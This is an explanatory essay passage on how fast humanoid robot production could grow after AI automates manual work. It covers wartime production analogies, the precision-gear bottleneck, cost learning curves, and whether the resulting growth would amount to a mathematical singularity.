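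Denain and Rivière ask how many humanoids the world could be making by the end of 2030 if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand for them shot up. They leave out robots building robots, and assume that ordinary engineers and factory workers run the expansion.

Wars give some idea of how production responds to sudden demand. American fighter plane output multiplied by 1.25 a year before the Second World War and by 2.8 a year during it. For Soviet tanks, the yearly multiplier rose from 1.32 to 1.91. In the cases considered most comparable, the multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Applying the same increase to humanoid robots gives an output of 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Other cases fall outside that range. American synthetic rubber production went from almost no growth to multiplying by 4.65 a year, while world production of small piloted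 drones sped up much less after Russia invaded Ukraine. These cases show that fast growth is possible, but they are a poor guide to the exact number of humanoids.

An estimate based on what the factories need is lower. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, though converting an American car plant can take as little as six months. Most components are plentiful. The main exception is precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. A typical humanoid needs 20 to 40. Manufacturers worldwide make about 3 million of one kind a year, and each humanoid in the study uses six of that kind. Even if robot makers bought all of them, they could build only 500,000 humanoids a year. Robots with more dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers.

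Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable. They think that 5 to 10 million is plausible if gear production expands aggressively, and that more than 15 million would need unusually good luck.

Accounting for robots that build robots might not change these figures much. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people to build the factories and at most 120,000 to run them. This leaves out the suppliers' workers, but there are billions of workers in the world, so these jobs could easily be filled. In the first few years, a shortage of factories and gears would limit production, so replacing assembly workers with robots would achieve little. Robots that build robots matter later, when the expansion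 would otherwise run out of workers.

If production reached 3 million humanoids a year in 2030 and then doubled every year, the billionth humanoid would be made in 2038. That is close to the fast end of the 10 to 20 years that Timothy B. Lee allows between a good prototype and mass use, and a one-year doubling time is already optimistic. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* projects more than 20 million robots about four years after full automation. Binder finds this broadly comparable with the Epoch AI study, and in his model energy, not robots, soon becomes the slowest thing to expand.

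### Whether this would be a singularity

Once Binder's economy has the right mix of industries, its doubling time is constant, so its growth is exponential rather than a singularity in the mathematical sense. It also doesn't fit the idea of a singularity as an unpredictable future very well, since Binder predicts it using a method from the 1930s and data from 2017. Such growth would still be an enormous break with the past, because American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, doubling about every 35 years.

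The name fits better if the machines improve as they multiply. In many industries, costs fall by a similar percentage each time total production doubles. If robots and everything needed to make them cost half as much, the same effort produces twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Forethought estimates from past cost trends that this halving would take one to five doublings of the number of robots. The figure for the economy as a whole is three.

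Suppose the first three doublings take a year each. The next three take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and so on. The total time in years is

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 6

This is the runaway pattern of a mathematical singularity, and something has to interrupt it.

Forethought estimates that Earth could support about 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, more than ten thousand for each person. This assumes that they run on 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth and use 100 watts each. Binder assumes a kilowatt each, which would allow a tenth as many. Forethought counted fewer than 100,000 existing humanoids, so reaching 10¹⁴ would take about thirty doublings. If nothing else interfered, this would take just under six years, with the last few doublings taking about 17 hours each.

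No known way of building a factory comes close to that. Suppose instead that the doubling time can't fall below about six weeks, roughly the time a rat population needs to double. The robots would reach that limit after nine doublings, a little over five years in. Growth would then be exponential again, and the remaining doublings would take another two to three years. A slower learning curve would make all of this take longer. If the growth rate took ten doublings to double, as in the slowest of the energy and farming sectors that Forethought lists, the first ten doublings alone would take ten years.

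The acceleration could also stop if a single part did not get cheaper. Forethought acknowledges that its calculation covers robots but not other equipment, any of which might improve more slowly. Past cost trends also come from industries that could use research and better components from other industries, so production alone may not have caused the improvement. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, discusses the case for weekly doubling times, which would almost certainly need the very small machines of the third stage.

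An industrial explosion might therefore include several years of runaway growth, with exponential growth before and after. Those years could reasonably be called a "singularity", but only if the machines kept getting easier to make. If the world just built more and more of today's robots, it would have crossed a threshold without entering a singularity.
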